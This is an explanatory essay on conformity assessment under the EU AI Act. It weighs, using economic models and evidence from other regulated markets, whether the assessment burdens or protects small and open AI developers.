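# Conformity assessment for AI and its effect on small and open developers

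## How products are checked before sale, and which AI systems must be

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows a product meets its legal requirements before it is sold or used. Kettles, toys, lifts and medical devices all go through some version of it, and the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, will require it for some AI systems too. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) cites the EU's general legal definition, which is demonstrating whether a product, process, service, system, person or body fulfils specified requirements. This definition does not require an outside inspector, so a maker that tests its own product, writes up the results and signs for them has carried out a conformity assessment.

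Conformity assessment costs money, and part of the cost stays the same however many copies the maker sells. Critics therefore expect it to burden small AI developers and open developers more than large companies. Open developers are the people, groups and firms that release models or software for anyone to download, use and change. Defenders reply that an assessment can give an unknown firm credibility it could not earn alone. Much of this depends on which kind of assessment the law requires, and from whom.

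### Who does what

In European product law, legislators write the requirements in general terms and leave the details to others. The maker designs and tests the product and compiles the technical documentation, a file that describes the product's design, tests and risks and, for an AI system, its data. The AI Act calls the maker the "provider", meaning whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name.

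Standards bodies turn the general requirements into specific ones. For AI, these bodies are CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. Once the European Commission cites one of their standards in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard. A maker who follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that the product complies with the requirements the standard covers. Using the standard is voluntary, but a maker who doesn't use it must show with its own argument and evidence that the product meets the requirements.

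The assessor is either the maker or a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU member state designates and the maker pays. Each member state also has a single national accreditation body, a public authority that examines whether notified bodies are competent and impartial.

Market surveillance authorities, which inspect goods already on the market, can demand the maker's file and order a product's withdrawal. They work largely by sampling. A 2026 sweep of nearly 1,700 online listings for childcare and gym products found that 42% lacked required details, according to The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026). The sweep covered information rules for ordinary consumer goods, not conformity assessment, but it gives some idea of how many violations can go unnoticed until authorities check.

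None of these parties licenses the product in advance. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, notes that the AI Act does not require authorisation by a public authority. The provider completes the assessment, issues an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. ANEC (2026), which represents consumers in standard-setting, describes the mark as meant for compliance authorities, although shoppers may read it as a sign of quality.

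The AI Act takes this system from the New Legislative Framework, a pair of laws from 2008. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), explains that the framework supplies standard provisions for each sector's law, including the assessment procedures and the rules for assessors. The European Commission (2025) counts 30 EU legal acts aligned with it. Its eight procedures, called modules A to H, range from a check by the maker alone to full quality assurance overseen by a notified body. The Commission is now revising the framework, partly because of what it calls inadequate practices of notified bodies, and CEN and CENELEC's *European Product Act* describes a package that would revise the rules on standards and market surveillance at the same time. Any change to the modules would reach makers slowly, since legislators would first have to write it into each sector's law.

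### Three routes to market

The maker of an electric kettle sold in Europe declares for itself that the kettle meets the rules. It tests the kettle for electrical safety, usually against a harmonised standard for household appliances, compiles the technical documentation, signs the declaration and adds the CE mark. No outside body has to check any of this before the kettle goes on sale, but the maker is responsible if the kettle gives people shocks. The AI Act calls this kind of self-assessment internal control.

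A notified body must be involved in checking a passenger lift before sale. Depending on the procedure the maker picks, the body examines the design, inspects the finished lift, or audits the maker's quality management system, meaning its documented procedures for controlling design, testing, changes and complaints. Module H1, one of the options for lifts, combines a quality system audit with a design examination. Jacobs and colleagues note that the AI Act's notified-body procedure largely mirrors this module. They also report a standing criticism among legal scholars that the assessors are private bodies under contract to the companies they assess.

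In the United States, a home blood-pressure monitor goes through a procedure with no direct counterpart in EU product law. Its maker notifies the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and compares the monitor with a predicate, a similar device legally on sale. The FDA clears the monitor if it finds it substantially equivalent to the predicate. Both devices must have the same intended use. If their technological characteristics differ, the differences must raise no new kind of question about safety and effectiveness, and data must show that the monitor is as safe and effective as the predicate. A maker that can't find a suitable predicate must use another, usually more demanding procedure.

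| | Self-declaration | Notified body | Substantial equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday example | Electric kettle (EU) | Passenger lift (EU) | Home blood-pressure monitor (US) |
| Who judges | The maker | An independent body that the maker hires | The FDA, a public regulator |
| Against what | The law's requirements, usually by way of harmonised standards | The law's requirements, usually by way of harmonised standards | A predicate device legally on sale |
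| Before or after sale | The maker checks before sale; authorities may check afterwards | The body certifies before sale and under some procedures returns for audits; authorities may also check afterwards | The FDA clears the device before sale, then may inspect the maker and collects reports of harm |
| Who pays | The maker, for staff time and testing | The maker, for staff time, testing and the body's fees | The maker, for staff time, testing and an FDA fee |
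| When the product changes | The maker updates the file and judges whether to assess again | The maker tells the body, which decides whether the certificate still holds | The maker files a new notification if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or greatly alters the intended use |

The AI Act uses self-declaration and notified bodies. It offers no route by comparison with an earlier product.

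### Which AI systems the Act covers

Only high-risk AI systems need a conformity assessment. The Act bans a short list of practices, and providers may sell lower-risk systems without an assessment. Providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms build into their own systems, have separate duties.

A system can be high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists these uses under eight points: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A provider can claim an exemption if its system poses no significant risk, for instance because the system only performs a narrow procedural task or tidies up work that a person has already done. A system cannot qualify for the exemption if it profiles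 individuals, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work.

An AI system can also be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. This applies if the system is a product covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the relevant law requires a third party to assess the product. In 2026 the EU narrowed what counts as a safety component. Software that serves only comfort, efficiency or convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

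Jacobs and colleagues see a flaw in tying the Act to older product law in this way. Where a sector's law lets makers assess a product themselves, an AI safety component in that product is not classed as high-risk, even if the AI is what makes the product dangerous. Some custom-made medical devices are also left out, although ordinary devices of the same risk class would need a notified body. Their reading of the text is sound, though all four work for the German Accreditation Body, which oversees assessors, and so may favour more outside assessment. The 2026 amendments keep the link to product law. This gap helps small developers by keeping some AI products out of the procedure altogether.

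### Who must use which route

Article 43 assigns each high-risk system to a conformity assessment route. The European Commission's *Article 43* gives the 2024 text, and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the changes that took effect on 27 July 2026.

For points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which cover everything on the list except biometrics, providers must use self-declaration, which does not involve a notified body. The Commission can move these uses to notified-body assessment, in whole or in part, without new primary legislation, after weighing how well self-declaration prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

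Biometric systems include those that recognise people from a distance, sort them by bodily traits or infer their emotions. Their providers may choose between self-declaration and a notified body only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are substitute rules that the Commission can adopt. A provider that has applied only part of a standard must use a notified body, as must every provider while neither standards nor common specifications exist. Toy makers have long worked under a similar rule. According to EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a page that the service keeps up to date, only the standard on quality management had appeared by October 2026, so a biometric provider seeking assessment today would have to use a notified body.

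Two kinds of biometric provider also deal with a public body. If the system is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority assesses it instead of a notified body. Since July 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been responsible for outside assessments of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or that form part of a very large online platform. The Office must delegate the work to notified bodies, and the provider pays.

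Annex I products follow the procedure in their own sector's law, even if the system falls under both annexes. If software that reads X-rays needs a notified body as a medical device, for example, the same body checks the AI Act's requirements in the same assessment. Putting AI into a product does not by itself oblige the maker to hire a notified body. Some sector laws let makers skip outside assessment if they have applied all the relevant harmonised standards. The amended Article 43 keeps that option for makers that have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

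The new Article 43(3) also requires an assessment of the maker's quality management system for Annex I products. The AI Act's own procedures treat that system as central, but Jacobs and colleagues, writing about the law before the amendments, found that several of the sector modules do not require an audit of it. A firm in one of those sectors may therefore face more work than under the 2024 text.

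The EU moved machinery to the part of Annex I that already covered vehicles and aircraft, where the AI Act's requirements apply only through each sector's own rules. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment, whichever route applies. For a system that continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider planned at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications.

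### When the rules apply

No provider has to complete the Act's assessments yet. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Parliament and the Council said that standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities, so keeping the old dates risked a significant rise in costs. For now, evidence on how the assessments affect small firms therefore has to come from forecasts and other fields of regulation.

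If at least one unit of a system was sold or put into service before the relevant date, the provider may keep selling the same type and model without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. This grace period has no fixed end, except for systems intended for use by public authorities, for which it ends on 2 August 2030.

### Fixed cost, concentration and size

A fixed compliance cost is the part of the cost of following a rule that does not grow with sales. If the fixed cost is F and a firm has n customers, the firm must recover F/n from each. With a hypothetical F of €60,000, a firm with 40 customers must recover €1,500 from each, while a firm with 4,000 customers must recover only €15. The complaint that assessment favours large companies is based on this difference. The strength of that complaint depends on how large F is and how much of the total cost is fixed, since a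 large company with many products has to assess each of them.

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. Economists often measure it with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. Five firms with 20% each give 5 × 20² = 2,000. If one leaves and the other four split its customers evenly, the index rises to 4 × 25² = 2,500. A firm with 1% of the market adds only one point, so its departure barely changes the index. Measuring effects on small developers therefore also requires counting firms.

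The AI Act now defines company size using two Commission recommendations, 2003/361/EC for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and 2025/1099 for small mid-caps, the next class up. To qualify for either class, a firm must stay within the staff limit and at least one of the two financial limits.

| Class | Staff | Annual turnover | Balance-sheet total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro (SME) | fewer than 10 | up to €2 million | up to €2 million |
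| Small (SME) | fewer than 50 | up to €10 million | up to €10 million |
| Medium (SME) | fewer than 250 | up to €50 million | up to €43 million |
| Small mid-cap | fewer than 750 | up to €150 million | up to €129 million |

A firm that belongs to a larger group must also count the group's staff and finances, so a ten-person subsidiary of a multinational is not an SME.

### A twelve-person firm

A hypothetical independent firm with 12 staff and a turnover of €1.5 million sells a CV-screening tool to 40 employers. The firm took an openly available language model, trained it further on job applications, and built software around it that ranks applicants against a job advertisement. With 12 staff, the firm is a small enterprise, just above the size limit for a micro one.

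The firm, not the developer of the underlying model, is the tool's provider, because it sells the tool under its own name. The tool is not part of a toy, a lift or any other Annex I product, so its classification depends on its use. That use is almost certainly high-risk, since the European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. The firm cannot claim the exemption for narrow procedural tasks, because the tool scores people on how well they would do a job, which is profiling. If the tool only converted CVs into a common layout, the firm might be able to claim the exemption, but it would then have to write down its reasoning and enter the system in an EU database.

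Employment tools fall under point 4 of Annex III, for which the route is self-declaration. The firm first needs a risk management system, a quality management system and technical documentation. Because it is small, it may simplify the last two. It then checks that the quality system meets the Act's rules, that the documentation shows compliance with each requirement for high-risk systems (including data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity), and that its development and monitoring of the tool match the documentation. It can sell the tool after signing the declaration, adding the CE mark and registering the tool in the EU database.

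The firm's deadline is 2 December 2027. If it has already sold the tool by then, the grace period applies, though this is unlikely to last long for a software company that keeps improving its product. After the first assessment, the firm can retrain the tool monthly without a new assessment, as long as it stays within limits it set out in advance. Extending the tool to decide which existing employees to promote would change its purpose, so the firm would have to assess it again.

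The firm never pays a notified body, and it could not get a certificate from one under the Act even if it wanted to. If an employer asks for an outside opinion, the firm can hire a private auditor, but the auditor's report has no standing under Article 43.

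## The case that assessment entrenches large firms

Small-business associations, industry bodies, open-source advocates and venture capitalists argue that conformity assessment favours large firms, and economists have offered theories of why it might. In these accounts, large firms spread a fixed cost over more sales, survive delays that would use up a start-up's cash, already have experience with regulators, and can lobby for rules that cost their rivals more to follow.

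### What the associations say

Toffaletti (2025) argues in *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* that large AI model developers with compliance teams can absorb the AI Act's burdens but SMEs cannot. Toffaletti is secretary general of the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which supports the Act's goals but objected to its timetable. By October 2025, CEN and CENELEC had published only 15 of the 45 technical standards foreseen, and only eight member states had clearly designated market surveillance authorities. A small firm therefore had to either guess what compliance meant and risk redoing the work, or hold back its product. Toffaletti wanted the high-risk duties to apply to SMEs no earlier than six months after standards, guidance and supervised test environments were ready.

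The German AI Association (2026) complains of enforcement "calibrated for large multinational enterprises". It also says that large customers use contracts to push legal duties onto small suppliers, who may have no control over how those customers use the system. ACT, an association of app developers, supports risk-based regulation of AI in its *Digital Omnibus Position Paper* (2026), but asks for duties that also reflect company size, so that the Act does not "favour firms with greater compliance capacity".

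The trade association DIGITALEUROPE objects mainly to assessing the same product under two laws. In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, its director general, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), describes a manufacturer whose production kept stopping at night because animals triggered the safety light barriers. The manufacturer developed an AI camera to tell people from other objects, but abandoned the project after looking at what the AI Act would require. The cost of compliance may have kept a useful product off the market, but Bonefeld-Dahl doesn't give the manufacturer's size, so the case can't show that the rules hurt small firms more. The 2026 amendments have since given machinery makers the relief they wanted. DIGITALEUROPE welcomed this in *AI omnibus* (2026), but complained that medical device companies, 95% of which it describes as SMEs and scale-ups, still face overlapping duties.

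None of these associations asks the EU to abolish assessment. The German AI Association even warns that making the simplified documentation for small firms too thin would hurt companies that depend on credible certification.

### How a fixed cost limits the number of firms

The Cournot model, a standard economic model of competition between a few firms, shows how a fixed cost can reduce their number. Suppose n identical firms sell the same product. Each unit costs c to make, and the market price is p = a − bQ, where Q is the firms' total output, a is the price at which nobody would buy, and b measures how fast the price falls as output grows. Each firm chooses its own output q, taking the others' output as given. Its profit before fixed costs is:

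(a − bQ − c) × q

Selling one more unit earns the firm p − c but lowers the price by b on each of the q units it sells. The firm stops expanding when the gain equals the loss, so a − bQ − c = bq. Since the firms are identical, Q = nq, and therefore:

q = (a − c) / (b(n + 1))

The margin on each unit, p − c, equals bq, or (a − c)/(n + 1). Multiplying the margin by q gives each firm's profit before fixed costs:

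(a − c)² / (b(n + 1)²)

Firms keep entering while this amount exceeds the fixed cost F. Entry stops when the two are equal, which gives the number of firms:

n = √((a − c)² / (bF)) − 1

Suppose (a − c)²/b is €100 million a year. If each firm's fixed cost, F, is €1 million a year, the market supports n = √100 − 1 = 9 firms. If F is €4 million, it supports √25 − 1 = 4.

| | F = €1 million | F = €4 million |
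|---|---|---|
| Firms | 9 | 4 |
| Herfindahl–Hirschman index | 1,111 | 2,500 |
| Margin per unit, as a share of (a − c) | 10% | 20% |
| All firms' fixed costs together | €9 million | €16 million |
| Customers' surplus (what buyers would have paid, minus what they did pay) | €40.5 million | €32 million |

F includes every fixed cost, such as developing the product, so the effect of assessment depends on how much it adds to the total. If assessment raises F from €1 million to €1.1 million, the market has room for eight firms instead of nine. If F and the size of the market both grew fourfold, all nine firms could stay, so fast growth in demand for AI could hide the effect of a costly rule.

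Free entry can bring in too many firms, because each newcomer gains partly by taking customers from the others and each pays the fixed cost again. The lecture notes *Static Models of Oligopoly*, which derive the same formula, cite a 1986 paper by Mankiw and Whinston on this point. With F at €1 million, the combined gain of buyers and sellers would be highest with four firms, not nine. But a rule that reaches four firms by raising F also raises every remaining firm's costs, and customers lose €8.5 million a year.

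### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that every firm's product is equally good and that buyers know what they are getting, so a certificate can't win a firm any customers. If assessment made buyers trust the product more, a would rise, but in the example a − c would have to double to offset the fourfold rise in F.

The model also leaves out harm to people who aren't customers, such as a job applicant rejected by a faulty CV-screening tool. If the assessments prevented more than €8.5 million of such harm a year, they would be worth their cost even with the loss of five firms.

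All the firms in the model are the same size, so it predicts how many leave but not which ones. The conclusion that small firms leave first also requires assuming that F does not shrink in proportion to sales. That assumption is more plausible for a firm-wide quality management system than for assessments that a company must repeat for each product. Open developers who give their work away have no sales to recover F from, so a donor, an employer or a volunteer has to cover it.

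### Delay and experience

Waiting for an assessment costs a start-up money even if the assessment itself is cheap. Suppose a start-up has €1.2 million in the bank and spends €100,000 a month. If it must wait six months to sell its first product, it uses up half its cash. A large company can pay its staff from the sales of other products while it waits.

Most providers of Annex III systems will need no outside approval, so for them the delay would come mainly from missing standards and guidance. According to EPRS, the Commission's consultations found that these gaps had made the burden heavier than expected. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the 2026 amendments "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU only bought time by postponing the deadlines.

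Experience also favours established firms. A company that has been through an assessment has templates, trained staff and some idea of what assessors expect, so its next assessment should cost less. A newcomer has to build all this from scratch or hire consultants. The German AI Association cites a small legal-technology firm that counted about a thousand pages of applicable regulatory material, more than it could study systematically. The association also says that before the 2026 amendments, assessors could hold small providers to quality management standards meant for large ones, and the providers had no formal legal basis for objecting. Its evidence consists of anonymous interviews, which show that some small firms struggle but don't measure how much less an experienced firm pays.

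### How large firms could shape the rules

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. He proposed that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. Firms prefer this to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who share it. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the US airline regulator, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. ProMarket (2021) explains that industries can obtain such regulation because a compact group of producers can organise and lobby more easily than a mass of poorly informed consumers.

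Stigler's study of truck weight limits comes closer to product rules. In the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with trains. Protecting the roads can't explain that difference. Stigler found that states set looser limits where farmers had more trucks, where longer railway journeys made trucks less of a threat to the railways, and where roads were better. The link with better roads also fits the explanation that states were protecting their highways.

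Economists now call this kind of theory regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in his article. According to a ProMarket retrospective, he overclaimed. Some of his own evidence also shows small firms benefiting from politics. When the United States limited oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. The AI Act's simpler paperwork for SMEs resembles those quotas more than it resembles the airline regulator.

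A firm can gain from a rule it must also obey if the rule raises its rivals' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive out a competitor. Predatory pricing costs a large firm more than its smaller victim, whereas a mandatory product standard might exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm. The dominant firm can gain even if its rivals stay in the market, because rivals with higher costs sell less, which lets it charge more or take a larger share. The strategy is profitable if it lets the dominant firm raise its price by more than its own average cost rises.

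Their model works mainly through the cost of making each extra unit, which a conformity assessment barely changes. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals’ Fixed Costs*, extended the idea to fixed costs and listed regulation among the ways to raise them. They showed that raising every firm's fixed costs equally can benefit the survivors if it drives out at least one rival. Suppose F is €3 million in the hypothetical market above. Four firms operate, each earning €4 million before fixed costs and €1 million after them. If F rises to just over €4 million, one firm leaves. The other three now earn €6.25 million each before fixed costs and about €2.25 million after them, more than double their earlier profit.

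If F rises only to €3.5 million, nobody leaves and each of the four firms loses €0.5 million. A large firm therefore gains only if the rule removes or deters a competitor that takes a noticeable share of sales. It has reason to worry about a promising start-up or a strong open model, but little reason to pay for a rule that drives out firms with 1% of the market.

Firms can influence costs by lobbying legislators or by writing technical standards. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) cites research that describes the bodies writing the AI Act's standards as open to influence from vendors.

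### Burden and motive

The claim that assessment burdens small firms more is independent of the claim that large firms sought it for that reason, though critics often merge the two. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes how the economist Sam Peltzman separates the reasons for creating a rule from whom it later serves. For example, requiring proof that new drugs are safe and effective may benefit patients on balance, even though large companies can handle the cost far better than small ones.

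Researchers can test the claim about burden without establishing anyone's intentions. They need to compare compliance spending as a share of revenue across firms of different sizes, then check whether fewer small firms enter, or more leave, than in a similar market without the rule. The associations' cost estimates are a start, but they come from interested parties and concern rules that don't yet apply.

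The claim that large firms sought AI rules in order to hurt smaller rivals requires evidence of what those firms asked for while legislators were writing the law, and of whether the legislators agreed. Internal documents showing that the firms expected the rules to hurt their rivals would be stronger evidence. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) makes the claim bluntly, saying that the "true purpose" of AI regulation is to suppress open-source innovation and deter start-ups. Its chief legal officer, Jai Ramaswamy, says that large technology companies used forums at the US Senate to push for licensing that would largely cut out competitors. That would be relevant evidence if the forum records confirm it. But a16z invests in start-ups, and a rule's harm to small firms doesn't prove that anyone proposed it for that purpose.

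Large companies' recent statements on open models are mixed. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were warning US policymakers about powerful open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, said such scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture. Two days later, NVIDIA's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models, while conceding that these models carry real risks. Microsoft and Meta signed it alongside Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and Hugging Face. Masnick's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google added their names within days, leaving Anthropic as the one leading developer that had not signed.

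VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to build the next one. These measures would burden Anthropic too, but by Hviid and Olczak's reasoning, a firm willing to accept a burden may still have a commercial motive. A company that sincerely feared its own technology might ask for the same measures, however, so this willingness doesn't show a commercial motive either.

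The American proposals mostly concern the most advanced models, not the CV-screening tools and other high-risk systems that need assessment under the AI Act. Large companies have lobbied to ease the Act's requirements. The *Position Paper on the European Commission’s Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) from CCIA Europe, which represents large technology companies, asked for later deadlines and a meaningful cut in regulatory burdens. This counts against the idea that large firms wanted the Act's burdens, although a 2026 paper isn't proof of what they wanted when the EU was negotiating the original law. Their stance on concessions for small firms would be better evidence, because a company hoping to use assessment against smaller rivals would want those rivals to pay the full cost.

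## The case that assessment protects small developers

The Cournot example assumed that buyers know how good each product is, but buyers of AI systems often don't. Buyers who can't judge quality tend to choose a supplier they have heard of, which shuts out capable newcomers. A certificate that buyers trust would give an unknown firm another way to win them over.

### When buyers can't judge quality

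Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to show how uncertainty about quality can destroy a market. In Akerlof's example, with prices given in euros, owners value their cars at anything from €0 to €20,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. Only the owners know which cars are good. At a price of €10,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth an average of €5,000 to their owners and €7,500 to buyers, so buyers refuse to pay €10,000. If the price drops to €7,500, the owners of the better cars among these withdraw them, and the average value to buyers falls to €5,625. The same happens at every price, so nobody trades, even though every car would be worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

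An employer choosing a CV-screening tool has a similar problem, because it rarely learns whether the tool rejected good applicants. Suppose a good tool is worth €2,000 a year to the employer and a bad one is worth nothing. The employer thinks a well-known firm's tool has a 90% chance of being good and an unknown firm's tool has a 40% chance, so it would pay up to €1,800 a year for the well-known firm's tool and €800 for the other. If a reliable certificate raises both chances to 95%, the employer would pay up to €1,900 for either, and the well-known firm loses its advantage. The certificate raises the amount the employer would pay the unknown firm by €1,100 a year, compared with €100 for the well-known firm.

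The unknown firm still has to cover the cost of assessment. If that is €60,000 a year, the firm needs 55 customers at €1,100 each to break even. With 40 customers, it would lose money unless the certificate brought in at least 15 more.

A certificate can protect small developers only if buyers believe it. Akerlof made the same point about schools. Grades can help an employer see past an applicant's background, but if employers consider a school unreliable, its grades do little for even its most talented students. Akerlof also warned that institutions set up to reduce uncertainty about quality can concentrate power, with bad effects of their own.

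### How approval can build demand

*Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) models a regulator that can keep a product off the market. Neither the firm nor the regulator knows the product's true quality, but the firm can pay for up to two tests and the regulator sees the results.

In a simplified version, suppose the firm's knowledge of its product is equivalent to two successes in six trials, an expected quality of 33%. Without regulation, the firm would sell the product and not pay for more tests. If the regulator requires an expected quality of 35%, the firm has to test first. One success brings the record to three out of seven, or 43%, which is enough for approval.

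These extra tests make buyers less uncertain about the products on sale. Carpenter and colleagues show that buyers then use more of the products and switch sooner from an inferior product to a better or cheaper one. Without the tests, buyers would stay longer with the product they know because the alternatives are more uncertain. This effect doesn't require buyers to dislike risk, and it would occur even if the regulator did little to improve average quality. It should help newcomers, who need customers to switch.

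The model has only one firm applying for approval and leaves out some of the costs of regulation, so it can't show whether more firms would enter. It also requires a regulator that can block sales and force firms to run tests, and whose findings the public can see and trust. The AI Act's self-declaration route gives no regulator the power to block a sale in advance.

### Coronary stents in Europe and the United States

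Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, tested the idea on coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold heart arteries open. From 2004 to 2013, European notified bodies accepted fairly small trials, while the FDA generally required large randomised trials showing that a stent worked well. The median stent entering the US market had 1,313 patients in its published trials, compared with 280 in the EU.

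Grennan and Town used monthly prices and sales from 788 hospitals to compare two groups of stents already on sale in Europe, one undergoing American trials and one not. Doctors' use of both groups was about equally variable at first. Over the next two years, use of the stents in American trials rose and became steadier, while use of the other group showed no clear change. Grennan and Town found no such pattern for artery-opening balloons, which faced similar rules in both regions, so better marketing is less likely to explain the result. Trials could also hurt a product, as when a stent called CoStar lost most of its European market share after its full results disappointed.

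They then estimated how many patients examined for blocked arteries would receive a stent at different levels of testing.

| Testing before sale | Patients given a stent |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| EU requirements | 24.0% |
| EU requirements plus 12 months of US-style trials | 27.9% |

Grennan and Town describe their comparison with no testing as illustrative, because every stent in their data had passed basic checks. The estimates also hold prices and the range of products fixed. Even so, the study is good evidence that credible testing can increase demand, at least among specialists who follow trial results closely.

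The stent market is much weaker evidence that testing helps small makers. An average of four manufacturers sold stents in the United States, compared with 21 in the EU. The gap was smaller within hospitals, where doctors used stents from three manufacturers in the United States and five in the EU.

Grennan and Town also simulated longer European trials, with each month costing $1.6 million. With a further year of trials, 76 new stents would enter over ten years if makers ignored the cost, but only 32 if they dropped products that couldn't earn it back. Buyers gained in both cases, partly because the products dropped first were weaker on average. Trials 16 or 17 months longer than the EU required were best for buyers, although the benefit fell by more than half after accounting for information already available in Europe from American trials. Longer testing can therefore benefit patients and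 still drive out manufacturers.

### Badges on eBay

The online marketplace eBay offers more direct evidence on entry. In *Certification, Reputation and Entry*, Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2019) studied what happened when eBay made its badge for good sellers harder to earn. More new sellers entered, especially in product categories where more existing sellers had lost the badge. Hui told the American Economic Association that the stricter badge attracted more sellers of both very high and very low quality. One plausible reason is that decent sellers who lost the badge improved the reputation of unbadged sellers as a group.

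A new eBay seller can start without a badge and earn one later, but a high-risk AI system will need its assessment before the first sale. The badge also helps buyers choose between sellers because many don't have it. Every high-risk AI system legally on sale under the new rules will carry the CE mark, so the mark can reassure buyers that an unknown firm meets the minimum requirements, but it can't show that the firm is better than its rivals.

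Sellers also respond to whatever a certificate measures. The American Marketing Association's *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (2026) describes another change, in which eBay tied its badge to measures such as on-time shipping. Sellers, particularly those close to the cutoff, improved on those measures. An AI standard that measured the wrong things could lead small firms to put their limited effort into them.

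### One set of rules for the whole EU

A firm that meets the AI Act's requirements can sell in every member state using the same assessment. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. Many participants welcomed a single European framework, and companies wanted technical standards that would translate the law into terms developers could use.

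A common mark could also replace some of the questionnaires that large customers send to suppliers. Suppose each questionnaire takes three working days at €500 a day. If the mark replaced them all, a firm with 40 such customers would save €60,000, which is what the hypothetical assessment costs. A firm with 20 would save half that and lose €30,000 overall. This benefit also grows with size, since firms with more customers would save more.

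Clear rules may make investors and customers less worried about legal trouble. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) argue in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* that regulation brings legal certainty and consumer trust. They quote Lucilla Sioli, head of the EU's AI Office: "You need the regulation to create trust, and that trust will stimulate innovation." Their example is aviation. The risk of a fatal accident on a US or Canadian departure was 1 in 25,000 in 1959, and the risk has since fallen to about 1 in 29 million in the US or EU. Regulation may well have helped people trust flying, but two companies build most large passenger jets, so aviation is a poor example of regulation protecting small firms.

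A published standard also lets a newcomer read some of what established firms learned through experience, though a firm building on someone else's model needs information from that developer too. Evidence from medical devices in the United States suggests that written rules cannot fully replace that experience. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) found that when the FDA eased its requirements for established types of device, innovation rose most among smaller firms with less regulatory experience. Rogers infers that knowledge of how to comply tends to stay inside the firms that have it.

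### How much extra demand would cover the cost

In the free-entry example, F rose from €1 million to €4 million. To keep all nine firms in the market, certification had to double a − c, the gap between the highest price any buyer would pay and the cost of making one unit. More generally, a − c must grow in proportion to the square root of F. If certification instead brings in more buyers with the same range of budgets, the total number of buyers must grow in proportion to F.

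| New F per firm | Increase in a − c that keeps nine firms | Or increase in the number of buyers |
|---|---|---|
| €1.1 million | 5% | 10% |
| €1.5 million | 22% | 50% |
| €2 million | 41% | 100% |
| €4 million | 100% | 300% |

Suppose a CV-screening tool costs €1,000 a year to supply to each customer, and the employer who values it most would pay €3,000. If F quadruples, certification must raise the amount that employer would pay to €5,000. If F rises by 10%, certification need only raise it to about €3,100.

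The stent estimates give a rough idea of how large an increase is realistic. Moving from no testing to EU testing raised use by 92%, which in this example would pay for nearly doubling F. A further year of trials added only 16%. The first credible check may therefore pay for itself even if later ones don't.

Large increases in demand are most plausible where buyers can't test the product themselves and a failure would be serious. A hospital can't safely test diagnostic software on patients. A public authority may have to defend its choice to losing bidders, and a recognised certificate makes that easier. An employer that fears discrimination claims may pay more for a certified screening tool.

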